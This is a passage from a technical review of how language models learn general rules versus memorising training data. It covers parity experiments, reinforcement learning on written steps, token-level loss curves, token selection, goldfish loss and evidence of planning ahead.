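Learning the rule lowers the training loss by about 4.2, and memorising the strings lowers it by another 12.5. Memorisation also takes little capacity. The 4,096 strings contain about 123,000 random bits in total, which would fit in about 34,000 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Reaching the lowest possible training loss requires memorising the strings, so the question is whether the model learns the rule before it memorises them.

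### Measuring the two times

At intervals during training, Wang and colleagues had each model generate 2,048 strings. The rule-learning time is the first training step at which more than 90 per cent of these strings reliably obey the rule in every group. The memorisation time is the first step at which more than 10 per cent are reliably exact copies of training strings. If the model learns the rule first, it generates valid strings that are mostly new between these two times.

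If the model memorises the training strings before it learns the rule, the share of valid strings it generates still rises, because every training string it copies obeys the rule. Rule-learning times later than the memorisation time were therefore discarded.

New valid strings don't show that the model computes parity, because it could store the valid groups in a table and recombine them. With G = 6, only 32 different groups are valid, and 4,096 training strings contain 24,576 groups, so the model has almost certainly seen every valid group hundreds of times. Such a table is still a general mechanism by the definition used here, since it gives the right rule bits on new strings.

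### Results for diffusion models

Most of the experiments used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted examples and generate all 36 bits together. Their rule-learning time depended mainly on group size:

| Group size | Approximate rule-learning time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 steps |
| 3 | 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 100,000 steps |
| 6 | unreliable |
| 9 or more | not within 1,000,000 steps |

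The number of training strings, N, hardly affected these times. Memorisation took about 35 × N^1.14 steps for every group size, which gives about 460,000 steps for 4,096 strings. Larger models reached both points sooner, but even the largest, with about 130 million parameters, failed to learn the rule for groups of nine or more.

The amount of data can therefore determine whether a model learns the rule, even if more data does not make the rule easier to learn. With G = 6 and only 1,024 or 2,048 strings, the models memorised the strings first and did not learn the rule. With between 4,096 and about 16,000 strings, memorisation took longer, so the models had enough time to learn the rule.

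However, the order of the two times doesn't explain every failure to learn the rule. With 65,536 strings and G = 6, only one of three runs learned the rule within a million steps. Memorisation couldn't have prevented the other two from learning it in that time, because the formula puts memorisation at around 11 million steps.

The number of bits in a rule doesn't determine how hard it is to learn. Wang and colleagues also trained diffusion models on strings with a fixed number of ones among all 36 bits, and the models learned this rule about as quickly as parity with groups of two. Each bit changes the count by at most one, so a partial count gives information about the total, as a partial running sum did in multiplication, whereas a partial parity gives no information about the final parity.

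### Results for next-token transformers

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on the same kind of strings with ordinary next-token training. For groups of up to six, these models also learned the rule before memorising the strings, and larger groups took longer. Memorisation time again depended mostly on the number of strings, N. For the main model, which had 22 million parameters, it was roughly 2.1 × N^0.97 steps.

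For 4,096 strings, this gives about 6,700 steps, while the diffusion model takes nearly 70 times as many. The next-token models also learned the rule faster, but less time passed between learning it and memorising the strings. Memorisation was also more abrupt, with the share of copies reaching 100 per cent within a few thousand steps, whereas the diffusion model's share was still rising after 800,000.

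The proposed explanation is that next-token training repeatedly gives the model the same prefixes, while a diffusion model gets different noise each time. Under teacher forcing, each string does give the model the same 36 prefixes on every pass through the data. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the two kinds of model also differ in their loss functions and attention masks. It could be tested by hiding or corrupting part of the prefix during training, as Frydenlund did on graphs, and checking whether memorisation slows down.

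The loss at each position shows whether the model learned the rule or memorised the strings. When it learned the rule, its loss fell at the last bit of each group. When it memorised the strings, its loss was lower on training strings than on new ones at nearly every position from about the 11th bit onwards. A rough count explains why the difference starts there. By the time the model predicts the 11th bit, it has seen nine random bits, so on average about eight of the 4,096 training strings match the prefix. Their next bits are often split unevenly between 0 and 1, so memorising them lowers the training loss. Shorter prefixes match far more strings, whose next bits are split almost evenly.

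For groups of six, chance may decide whether the model learns the rule or memorises the examples first. In repeated runs with 4,096 strings, learning the rule took from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps, while the formula fitted to this group size puts memorisation at about 9,000. In the slowest run, copying may account for some of the rise in valid strings. Moderate weight decay helped separate the two times because it delayed memorisation more than rule learning. Very strong weight decay slowed both.

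With batches of 256 strings, 6,700 steps are about 420 passes through the training set. Bai and colleagues trained their multiplication model for only 60 passes. The tasks and settings are too different for a direct comparison, but the difference supports the suggestion that their model got stuck on the middle digits because it hadn't had time to memorise them.

### Fresh data and written steps

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied parity with online data. The prompt is a list of d random bits, and the model must give their parity, either immediately or after writing out intermediate steps. With 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number, an example with five bits looks like this:

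```
Prompt:         1 0 1 0 0
Short answer:   0 end
Long answer:    1 1 0 0 0 end
```

Each token of the long answer is the parity of the bits up to that point. To write the next one, the model copies the previous token if the new bit is 0 and flips it if the new bit is 1, so every token, including the final parity, is an easy token. In the short answer, the parity is a hard token because the model has to combine all d bits at once.

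In the main experiments, d was 50, which allows about 10¹⁵ prompts, so the model almost never saw the same one twice. After nearly 13 million training sequences, the short answers were no more accurate than random guessing. Even a shallow transformer can represent the parity of any number of bits, so the networks were large enough. With 11 or 12 bits, some runs eventually learned to give the correct short answer.

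Together, the two studies suggest three possible outcomes for a parity token when the rule involves too many bits to learn directly. If examples repeat and the model has spare capacity, it can memorise the token. If the examples are always fresh, the model's accuracy on the token stays at chance. If the training text includes the intermediate steps, the final parity becomes easy to predict and the model can learn it.

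The size of each step also matters. In a variation with 15 bits, some answers skipped every other intermediate parity, so most of their tokens required two new bits instead of one. The models learned the complete sequences first and the shortened ones in a separate jump later in training.

### Why a model may not use steps it has learned

Let p be the share of long answers in the training data. After training, the models wrote long answers with probability p and got them right. They wrote short answers the rest of the time and guessed. When tokens are drawn at random from the model's distribution, accuracy is therefore

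p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

which is 62.5 per cent for p = 0.25.

With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the same model was right only half the time. The long answer always starts with the first input bit, and a guessed short answer matches that bit half the time. The first input bit therefore has probability (1 + p)/2 and is always the greedy choice. After it, the probabilities of continuing and stopping are

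continue: 2p / (1 + p)

stop: (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Stopping is more likely than continuing whenever p is below one third. For p = 0.25, the model stops with probability 0.6 and continues with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding therefore stops and gives the first input bit as the answer, which is right half the time. In the experiments, the transformers' greedy accuracy rose from chance to perfect when p was about one third, as this calculation predicts.

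A model can score at chance under greedy decoding and still have learned something useful. Training has left it at a plateau on the first token of a short answer, but it can solve the problem whenever it happens to write out the steps.

### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. STaR, the simplest of the three algorithms that Tsilivis and colleagues tried, discards the wrong answers, applies next-token training to the right ones, and then repeats the process with the updated model.

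A long answer is always correct and a short one is correct half the time, so discarding the wrong answers raises the share of long ones. If the share before a round is p, the share afterwards is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

This doubles the ratio of long to short answers in every round. For a model that starts with 5 per cent long answers, the formulas predict the following, assuming that it has learned the steps perfectly:

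| Rounds | Long answers | Accuracy with random sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 59% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 73% | 100% |

Greedy accuracy jumps when the share of long answers passes one third. The model does not learn from this process to find the parity in one step, so the hard token remains as hard as before, but the model stops relying on it.

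In the experiments with 50 bits and 25 per cent long answers, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent almost as soon as reinforcement learning began. The typical answer grew from one token to 50. The other two algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, gave similar results.

### The conditions of the theorem

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simpler model, which uses a separate linear predictor for each answer token. Each predictor after the first also receives the product of the previous token with each input bit. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, one of these products is the next running parity, so training only has to pick out that product.

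The theorem requires all of the following:

- Training starts with next-token prediction on fresh examples, with a penalty on large weights, and fewer than a third of the answers are long.
- Reinforcement learning uses STaR, and the reward checks the whole answer, including any written steps.
- Long answers are not exponentially rare. Their share may shrink as the number of bits grows, but only as fast as some fixed power of 1/d.

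Under these conditions, greedy decoding performs at chance after the first stage. It becomes perfect after a number of rounds at most proportional to log((1 − p)/p), and the total number of training steps grows only polynomially with d.

The proof is limited evidence about transformers because its predictor for the first token is a weighted sum of the input bits, which can't represent the parity of two or more bits. This assumption guarantees the failure on short answers. A transformer can represent parity, and the evidence that it doesn't learn it comes from the experiments and from the known difficulty of learning parity by gradient descent. The threshold of one third is more general, since a separate lemma derives it for any predictor that can use every parity feature except the parity of all the bits.

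### When reinforcement learning fails

Reinforcement learning amplifies correct long answers, so the model must already be able to produce some. It often failed when started too early. With 5 per cent long answers in the training data, reinforcement learning was unreliable when started after 20,000 steps of next-token training but worked more often when started after 50,000.

In a more specific test, Tsilivis and colleagues used the variation with skipped steps and added a length penalty to the reward. After 50,000 training steps, the model had learned the shortened sequences, and reinforcement learning from that point produced accurate, shorter answers. The same penalty made reinforcement learning fail when it started earlier, when the model had learned only the complete sequences.

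The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 models trained from scratch to multiply two numbers, with the written calculation included in only some examples. When 10 or 25 per cent of the examples included it, greedy accuracy stayed near zero during next-token training, but reinforcement learning usually raised accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. The exception was seven-digit multiplication with the calculation in 10 per cent of examples, where none of the three runs learned the written calculation, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to amplify.

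Reinforcement learning can also teach the steps themselves if the reward scores each step separately. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that, with this kind of reward, a simplified transformer can learn every step of a written parity calculation in a single update. Such a reward provides the same step-by-step signal as long answers do in next-token training.

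## Ordinary text: when each token is learned and which are memorised

The researchers wrote the rule for the parity strings, so they knew which bits a model could predict on new strings. Nobody knows this for every token in a web page or a book, but we can record each token's loss during pretraining (the first stage of training, on ordinary text) and look for tokens that the model learns late, memorises or never learns.

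### Fitting a step to each token's loss

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that ran the parity study) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. Throughout training, they measured the loss of individual tokens in held-out passages. They treated each occurrence separately, so the same word could count as learned early in one sentence and late in another.

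Many of the curves stayed roughly level, dropped over a fairly short period and then levelled off again. The researchers fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to each one:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

Here a is the training step and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The learning time τ is the step halfway down the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, and λ is its steepness. The median Δ was about 0.8, so a typical drop multiplied the probability of the correct token by about 2.3, much less than the increase from a guess to near certainty.

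A sigmoid with a small λ can also describe a slow decline, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model learned a token suddenly. The repeated runs are better evidence that the timing is real. In the examples Wang and colleagues show from three runs with different random seeds, each token's loss fell at about the same point in all three.

On average, the model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first, then those in mathematics, and those in code last. It learned common tokens before rare ones. It also learned tokens later if it needed more of the preceding text to predict them, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context. But a token that needs a long context isn't necessarily hard. Copying a surname from 300 tokens earlier takes one look-up, while deducing the culprit from three clues in the previous sentence takes several steps.

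### How separate steps produce a smooth average

The average loss of a language model falls smoothly, roughly as a power law:

L(a) = E + k·a^(−α)

The slope of this curve shrinks in proportion to a^(−(α+1)). If every token's drop has about the same size and shape, the number of tokens the model is learning at any moment must shrink at the same rate. For example, if α were 0.5, that number would fall to about 35 per cent of its previous value each time the training time doubled.

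Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the average drop in loss had nearly the same shape in every group. They then gave all tokens one shared shape, placed a copy at each measured learning time, and added up the copies. The result closely matched the rate at which the average loss fell. In a check on models with 19 million parameters, R² was between 0.955 and 0.988 for four combinations of training data and tokeniser.

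Some of this agreement is built in, because the learning times come from the same curves that make up the average. But it also shows that one curve shape shared by all tokens is enough to reproduce the average, so the smooth curve mostly reflects when tokens are learned. The average can therefore be smooth even when individual tokens have long plateaus, including plateaus that never end.

These curves are for held-out passages, so a falling loss means the model learned something that works on new text rather than memorising the passage, unless the training data also contained a copy of it.

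### The same analysis on arithmetic

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a synthetic task in which a transformer evaluates arithmetic expressions modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The expressions ranged in length from 1 to 10, and the loss covered only the final answer.

The individual curves were much cleaner than in natural text, where tokens start and finish at different losses, the curves are noisy, and some rise again as the model forgets. Here, guessing among the 23 possible answers gives a loss of ln 23 ≈ 3.14, and a model that has learned the rule reaches almost zero. The average curve also had a different shape. With equal numbers of expressions of each length, it fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, so the mixture of difficulties in the data clearly affects it.

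The model learned short expressions first and long ones last. It saw each of its 51.2 million examples only once, so it couldn't have learned the answers by repetition. It had no other answer tokens to learn from, so any help with long expressions must have come from shorter ones, as in the graph experiments with mixed path lengths.

Two interventions show which examples were useful at a given stage. The researchers resumed training from three checkpoints and assigned wrong answers to some of the expressions that an earlier run had never learned, which made up 5 per cent of the data. This hardly affected the loss over the next 10,000 steps. In another test, they moved 10 percentage points of the training mix from expressions learned early to expressions the model was about to learn. Training then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast.

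The wrong answers matter for ordinary text because every expression in this task has a rule, yet the expressions the model hadn't learned were no more useful to it than noise. So if a token's loss stays high, we can't tell from the loss whether the token has no rule or has one the model hasn't learned.

In natural text, a similar change to the training mix had a smaller effect. The researchers gave more weight to passages with many tokens that the model was due to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the held-out loss fell about 11 per cent faster.

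### Choosing which tokens to train on

Two years earlier, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, had selected individual tokens instead of whole passages. They first continued the training of a small existing model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and sorted about 320,000 held-out tokens by how their loss changed:

| Loss at the start | Loss at the end | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
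| Low | Low | 51% |
| High | Low | 26% |
| High | High | 11% |
| Low | High | 12% |

Lin and colleagues call tokens "easy" or "hard" according to their loss, not the computation they require. They suggest that the persistently high losses are probably due to real unpredictability, but they didn't test this. Loss would also stay high on tokens that follow a rule the model failed to learn.

Their selection method uses a reference model, which they trained on a smaller, high-quality set of texts. For each token, they calculated the excess loss:

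excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

They then trained only on the 60 or 70 per cent of tokens with the highest excess loss. The model still received every token as input. These invented values illustrate how the method ranks different tokens:

| Token | Loss in training | Reference loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street name copied from earlier in the text | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
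| Digit of an unfamiliar phone number | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Answer to a sum that only the reference model can solve | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Culprit's surname, which neither model can deduce | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

The method can separate unpredictable tokens from learnable ones only if the reference model has learned the rule. But the reference model starts from the same base model and also learns by next-token prediction, so if this training misses a rule, both models will probably miss it. The method will then tend to leave out the surname, treating it like the phone number.

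After selective training, the small model averaged 38.1 per cent on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.6 per cent after ordinary training on the same text. However, the reference model had learned from half a billion tokens of curated mathematics, some of them written by GPT models, so part of the gain may come from favouring text that resembles this material. When Lin and colleagues instead built the reference model from the training text itself, the average gain was at most 3.3 per cent.

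Later comparisons are less favourable to Rho-1. *ESLM* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that Rho-1 used 1.89 × 10¹⁷ operations, while a simplified version of the rival used 1.65 × 10¹⁷. Selecting tokens at random used 6.69 × 10¹⁷, so it matters which tokens are left out. *ssToken* (2025) still describes the gains of token-selection methods over training on all the data as substantial.

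*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) tested the method in instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example instructions and answers. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Llama-3.2-3B, in per cent.

| Tokens in the loss | Mathematics test | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| Selected by Rho-1 | 14.7 | 44.9 |
| Selected at random | 11.3 | 45.3 |

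Here, selection made the model worse at the target skill but better at preserving its general skills. Random selection preserved those just as well. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that selection also doesn't save much computing, because the network still has to process the whole passage forwards and backwards.

None of these results shows that easy tokens kept the model from learning hard ones. Rho-1 removes easy tokens and unpredictable tokens together, so we can't tell which removal helped.

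### Tokens with no rule and tokens with a missed rule

Suppose a training page contains "Call the clinic on 555 0142". The text before the number doesn't determine its last four digits, so no general rule could predict them for a new clinic. A model that gives the right digits must have stored them. Storing them may be a privacy problem, but it isn't a failure to learn a rule.

Suppose an invoice lists three prices and then their total. Adding the prices gives the total on any invoice. If the model can complete the invoices in its training data but guesses the totals on new ones, it has memorised a position that it could have learned by a general rule. The same thing happened at the first node of the path-star graphs.

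The usual test doesn't distinguish the two cases, because training accuracy is high and held-out accuracy is at chance in both. To tell them apart, we also have to know whether any predictor could do better than chance on new examples, as we knew for the parity strings.

Facts such as "the capital of Peru is Lima" are in between. The prompt alone doesn't imply the answer, but a model can learn it from one text and use it in another. The model likewise had to memorise the edges of a fixed graph but could then use them to solve new problems.

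### How memorised passages develop in the Pythia models

Most research on memorisation in ordinary text looks at whole passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and many saved checkpoints. It counts a sequence as memorised if a model given the first 32 tokens reproduces the next 32 exactly under greedy decoding.

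They compared 32 recited sequences, which occur more than five times in the training data, with 32 recollected sequences, which occur at most five times. Two control groups of the same size contained frequent and rare sequences that the model hadn't memorised.

To find out what changed the loss of a sequence, they split each parameter update into parts. One part comes from each training example in the batch, and another comes from weight decay. If uⱼ is part j of the update and Φ is the average gradient of the sequence's loss along the path of the update, then

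change in loss = −Σⱼ ‖Φ‖ · ‖uⱼ‖ · cos(Φ, uⱼ)

One length measures how sensitive the sequence's loss is to the parameters, and the other measures how far the update moves them. The cosine measures how closely the two vectors align. That part of the update lowers the sequence's loss if the cosine is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative.

With plain gradient descent and a tiny step, the cosine between a sequence's gradient and the part of the update it contributes would be 1. Pythia's optimiser rescales the step for each parameter, which turns the update away from the gradient. For the one-billion-parameter model, the cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. If the gradients and updates had the same lengths in each group, training on a recited sequence would therefore lower that sequence's loss about twice as much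 as training on a control would lower the control's.

**Effect of other training text.** From about step 256, updates from other text tended to raise the loss on recited sequences, so the model kept forgetting them and had to relearn them from the repetitions. Such updates tended to have little effect on the loss on recollected sequences. That may partly be a selection effect, because the recollected group includes only rare sequences that the final model still remembers. Rare sequences that later training overwrote would have been counted as controls.

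Memorised sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where forgetting was also strongest. The alignment of a sequence with its own update was highest in the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each position separately. But setting a very small number of influential parameters to zero stopped the model from reproducing the sequences, and most of those parameters were in attention layers. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough, though a model could need a head for recall and still store the text elsewhere.

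Memorisation began less than 1 per cent of the way through training. The loss on recited sequences had separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences had done so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model gave the highest probability to the correct token at more than 80 per cent of the positions in memorised sequences. The share in the controls was a little over half as large, so ordinary prediction accounts for part of the 80 per cent. Accuracy on a test of basic grammar also levelled off around this time. In these models, general learning and memorisation happened together, whereas in the parity experiments the successful models learned the rule first.

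Eichin and colleagues didn't have Pythia's saved optimiser states, so they simulated the updates without momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates. They also averaged the loss over each sequence and didn't check which tokens a general rule could predict. A recited sequence could mix grammar the model has learned, names it has to memorise and a few tokens whose rule it hasn't learned, and the average would not distinguish them.

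### Random strings and prose

Memorisation also requires the model to distinguish the current training example from the others. In a Delft master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) argues that this determines how fast a model memorises a text. He trained small transformers on 250 extracts from Wikipedia and 250 random strings. They memorised the Wikipedia text faster than strings of random digits, but more slowly than random strings drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

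Networks memorise random strings over a large vocabulary faster, even though these strings contain more information. Álvarez Lucendo attributes this to each token being a better clue to which string it belongs to. In a further experiment with 2,000 strings, he kept the information in the prompt at 240 bits and changed how many tokens carried it. Identifying one string out of 2,000 takes about 11 bits, or six tokens from a vocabulary of 4 but only two from a vocabulary of 1,024. As he predicted, the networks memorised the continuations fastest with the larger vocabulary.

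The prompts in that experiment also shrank from 120 tokens to 24, so we can't separate the effect of more distinctive tokens from that of shorter prompts. In other experiments, the networks took longer when more prompt tokens jointly determined the next one, but those datasets also contained more combinations to store. The simplest rule, based on the previous token and the position, needs at most 5,000 table entries, and adding one prompt token raises the limit to 500,000. The simplest rule also works on new strings, so perfect recall of the training strings doesn't prove that the network memorised them one by one.

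Álvarez Lucendo acknowledges that his networks had only 6 or 24 million parameters and that his experiments on natural language found no effect. For example, adding a unique token at a fixed place in the prompt didn't speed up memorisation. The thesis makes a plausible case for its explanation in small networks and artificial strings, but doesn't establish it for large models or prose.

The idea may help explain why path-star networks could memorise the first node so easily. With 100 possible labels, three places in the edge list allow a million combinations, so three or four labels are usually enough to identify one of 200,000 training graphs. Recognising a graph from a few labels in fixed places is simpler than finding the path, which takes several dependent look-ups.

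### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, prevent exact recall by leaving some tokens out of the loss. Their goldfish loss is

L = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where Gᵢ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that remain. With k = 4, the method drops about one token in four. The model still receives the dropped tokens as input when it predicts later ones.

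The method decides whether to drop each token based on the 13 tokens before it, so it drops the same tokens from every copy of a passage. If the choice changed each time the passage appeared, the model would eventually train on every token.

During generation, the model has to guess each dropped token, and one wrong guess can make its output diverge from the original text. Hans and colleagues calculate that a model that gives each correct token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999 has a 77 per cent chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly. If it gives one token in three a probability of 0.95 instead, that chance falls to about 1 per cent.

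"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" reports an extreme test in which a model with 7 billion parameters was trained for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss, the model memorised 84 articles word for word. With the goldfish loss and k = 4, it memorised none.

They also trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With k = 3 or 4, the overlap between its output and these passages was mostly no greater than for a model never trained on them. With k = 4, 81 per cent of the generated passages first differed from the original at a dropped token. The model evidently didn't learn the dropped tokens from the loss at the other positions, which suggests that memorisation is largely specific to the positions included in the loss.

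Exact recall is a strict measure because a single wrong token breaks it. In the extreme test, the sequences that the goldfish model's output shared with the articles were still about twice as long as those shared by the output of a model that had never seen the articles. The 84 to 0 comparison therefore overstates how much less the goldfish model had stored.

The goldfish loss had no consistent effect on standard benchmarks. The model learned more slowly per token of text, but about equally well per token counted in the loss. This makes sense for tokens that follow a rule, because a model that isn't trained to predict the total on one invoice can still learn addition from others. But the method doesn't make a difficult rule easier to find, so we wouldn't expect it to help if the model memorises totals because it can't learn to add.

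### Whether models miss rules in ordinary text

None of these studies shows that a model memorised a token in ordinary text when it could have learned a rule to predict it. The token-level curves come from held-out text, and the studies of memorised passages don't separate names and numbers from tokens that a rule could predict.

A convincing demonstration could use the invoices. The model would have to complete the totals on training invoices but fail on new invoices of the same kind. A network of the same size, trained on the same data with a change such as multi-token prediction, would then have to learn the rule for the totals. Without this second result, the model might have failed because the rule was too difficult for a network of that size or for that amount of data. Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless training provided this evidence for path-star graphs, but no work discussed here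 provides it for ordinary text.

When a model misses a rule in ordinary text, its loss on the affected tokens may also be more likely to stay high than to fall through memorisation. Developers often use most pretraining text only once or a few times, which is closer to online data than to a small training set repeated hundreds of times. Memorised answers should therefore be concentrated in passages with many copies.

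## Whether language models choose early words with later ones in view

In ordinary text, grammar and rhyme provide some clear cases where an early word depends on a later one. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper". If next-token training did not teach the model to plan such choices, the model would pick the more common article and then have to find a noun that fits. Researchers can test for planning by checking whether the model represents the noun internally before it writes the article.

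### How later losses train earlier positions

In a transformer, later positions can read a position's internal state through attention. Backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse, so the loss on a later token also trains what the network computes at earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by treating each position i as if it had its own copy θᵢ of the parameters. If ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j, the gradient is

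∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token, and those with j > i train it to provide information for later predictions.

These extra terms don't keep a network from failing the path-star task. Each one contains the residual at position j, so the later nodes contribute almost no gradient once the Clever Hans cheat has fitted them. The terms also reward an early state for helping to predict a later token only when the words in between are correct. The training signal for choosing those words well comes from their own losses.

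### Training with that gradient blocked

Wu and colleagues describe two ways an earlier state could help later predictions. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that it needs only later. With breadcrumbs, the features that help with the current token happen to help with later ones too. To distinguish the two, they used myopic training, which lets later positions read earlier states but stops later losses from sending gradient into them. A network trained this way can still leave breadcrumbs, but it isn't trained to pre-cache.

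They first tried a task designed to require pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions if it is on. A two-layer network can solve this by computing sin(10x) at every position in its first layer, even though that position's own output doesn't use it, and adding up the values from the ten previous positions in its second. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26 on the scale in this table.

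| Positions that need the sum | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The network learned to compute and store sines even when only 1 per cent of positions needed the sum and about 90 per cent of the stored sines were never used.

On ordinary text, blocking the gradient did much less harm. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. At this size, most of the useful information in earlier states seems to be breadcrumbs.

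The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, which Wu and colleagues tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, they started from checkpoints that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap may come from disrupting computations the larger models had learned. The passages were also too short to reveal preparation for anything more than 64 tokens ahead.

### Reading information and changing the output

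Pre-caching shows that a network stores information for later, but not that it uses this information to choose the current word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore call something planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

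A probe can't establish either, because it only tests whether the information can be read from the model's internal state. Hanna and Ameisen demonstrate this with prompts that ask the model to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. At the end of the prompt, a probe could often predict which of four animals the model would choose. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer.

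They then replaced the model's state at that token, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models tested, fewer than 10 per cent of the stories switched to that animal, and most kept the original one. The models could presumably infer the animal again from the rest of the prompt, so the information the probe found didn't control the choice.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

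Hanna and Ameisen ran their main experiments on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, generated the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them and rewrote some. The correct article was "a" for 77 per cent of the descriptions. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

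To find out how, they used transcoders, extra networks that imitate the model's feed-forward layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the score of the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. For the prompt about financial records, one such feature represents "accountant".

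They altered these features in two ways:

- Where the model had chosen the right article, they set the planning features to zero, which made "an" less likely.
- Where it had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely.

Neither change had much effect on examples that needed "a", probably because the models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five didn't help.

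The feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" mostly through later features that promote the article. Because the two words often occur together, the feature might instead have raised the score directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the experiment with all other features frozen, and the effects were much weaker.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar effect in 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". They averaged the model's internal state over the questions for each answer, took the difference between the two averages, and added 1.5 times that difference at one token near the end of a new question. In every model, this made the other noun more frequent and shifted the choice of article before it.

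Many of these were base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning. Their results show that next-token training can teach a model to choose a word with a later one in view.

The choice between "a" and "an" may be easier to learn than the first node of a path because the article doesn't determine the noun that follows. After "an", the model still has to use the description to choose between "accountant", "architect" and "engineer". The loss on the noun therefore trains the model to work out the profession, and the same computation can help it choose the article. On the path-star graph, the correct first node determines the next one, so the loss on the next node doesn't help the model learn to choose the first.

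### Models that know the number but miss the verb

A second test by Hanna and Ameisen shows that models don't learn every early choice of this kind. The prompt describes some animals, removes a few and continues "Now, there". If one animal is left, the model has to write "is" before "1".

| Parameters | Chooses "an" when needed | Chooses "is" when needed | Planning features when "an" is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
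| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | fails | few |
| 4 billion | sometimes | just below chance | far fewer when wrong than when right |
| 8 billion | more often | always | far fewer when wrong than when right |
| 14 billion | over 80% | always | many, even when wrong |

The small models could do the subtraction but didn't use it to choose the verb, one token before the number. When the researchers supplied the verb, these models nearly always gave the correct number, even if the verb was wrong, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

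The Clever Hans cheat doesn't seem to explain why the small models failed to choose the right verb. A network could cheat by writing "1" after every "is", but when the small models were given a wrong verb, they ignored it and did the subtraction. The 14-billion-parameter model was more likely to follow a wrong "is" with "1", yet it had learned to choose the right verb.

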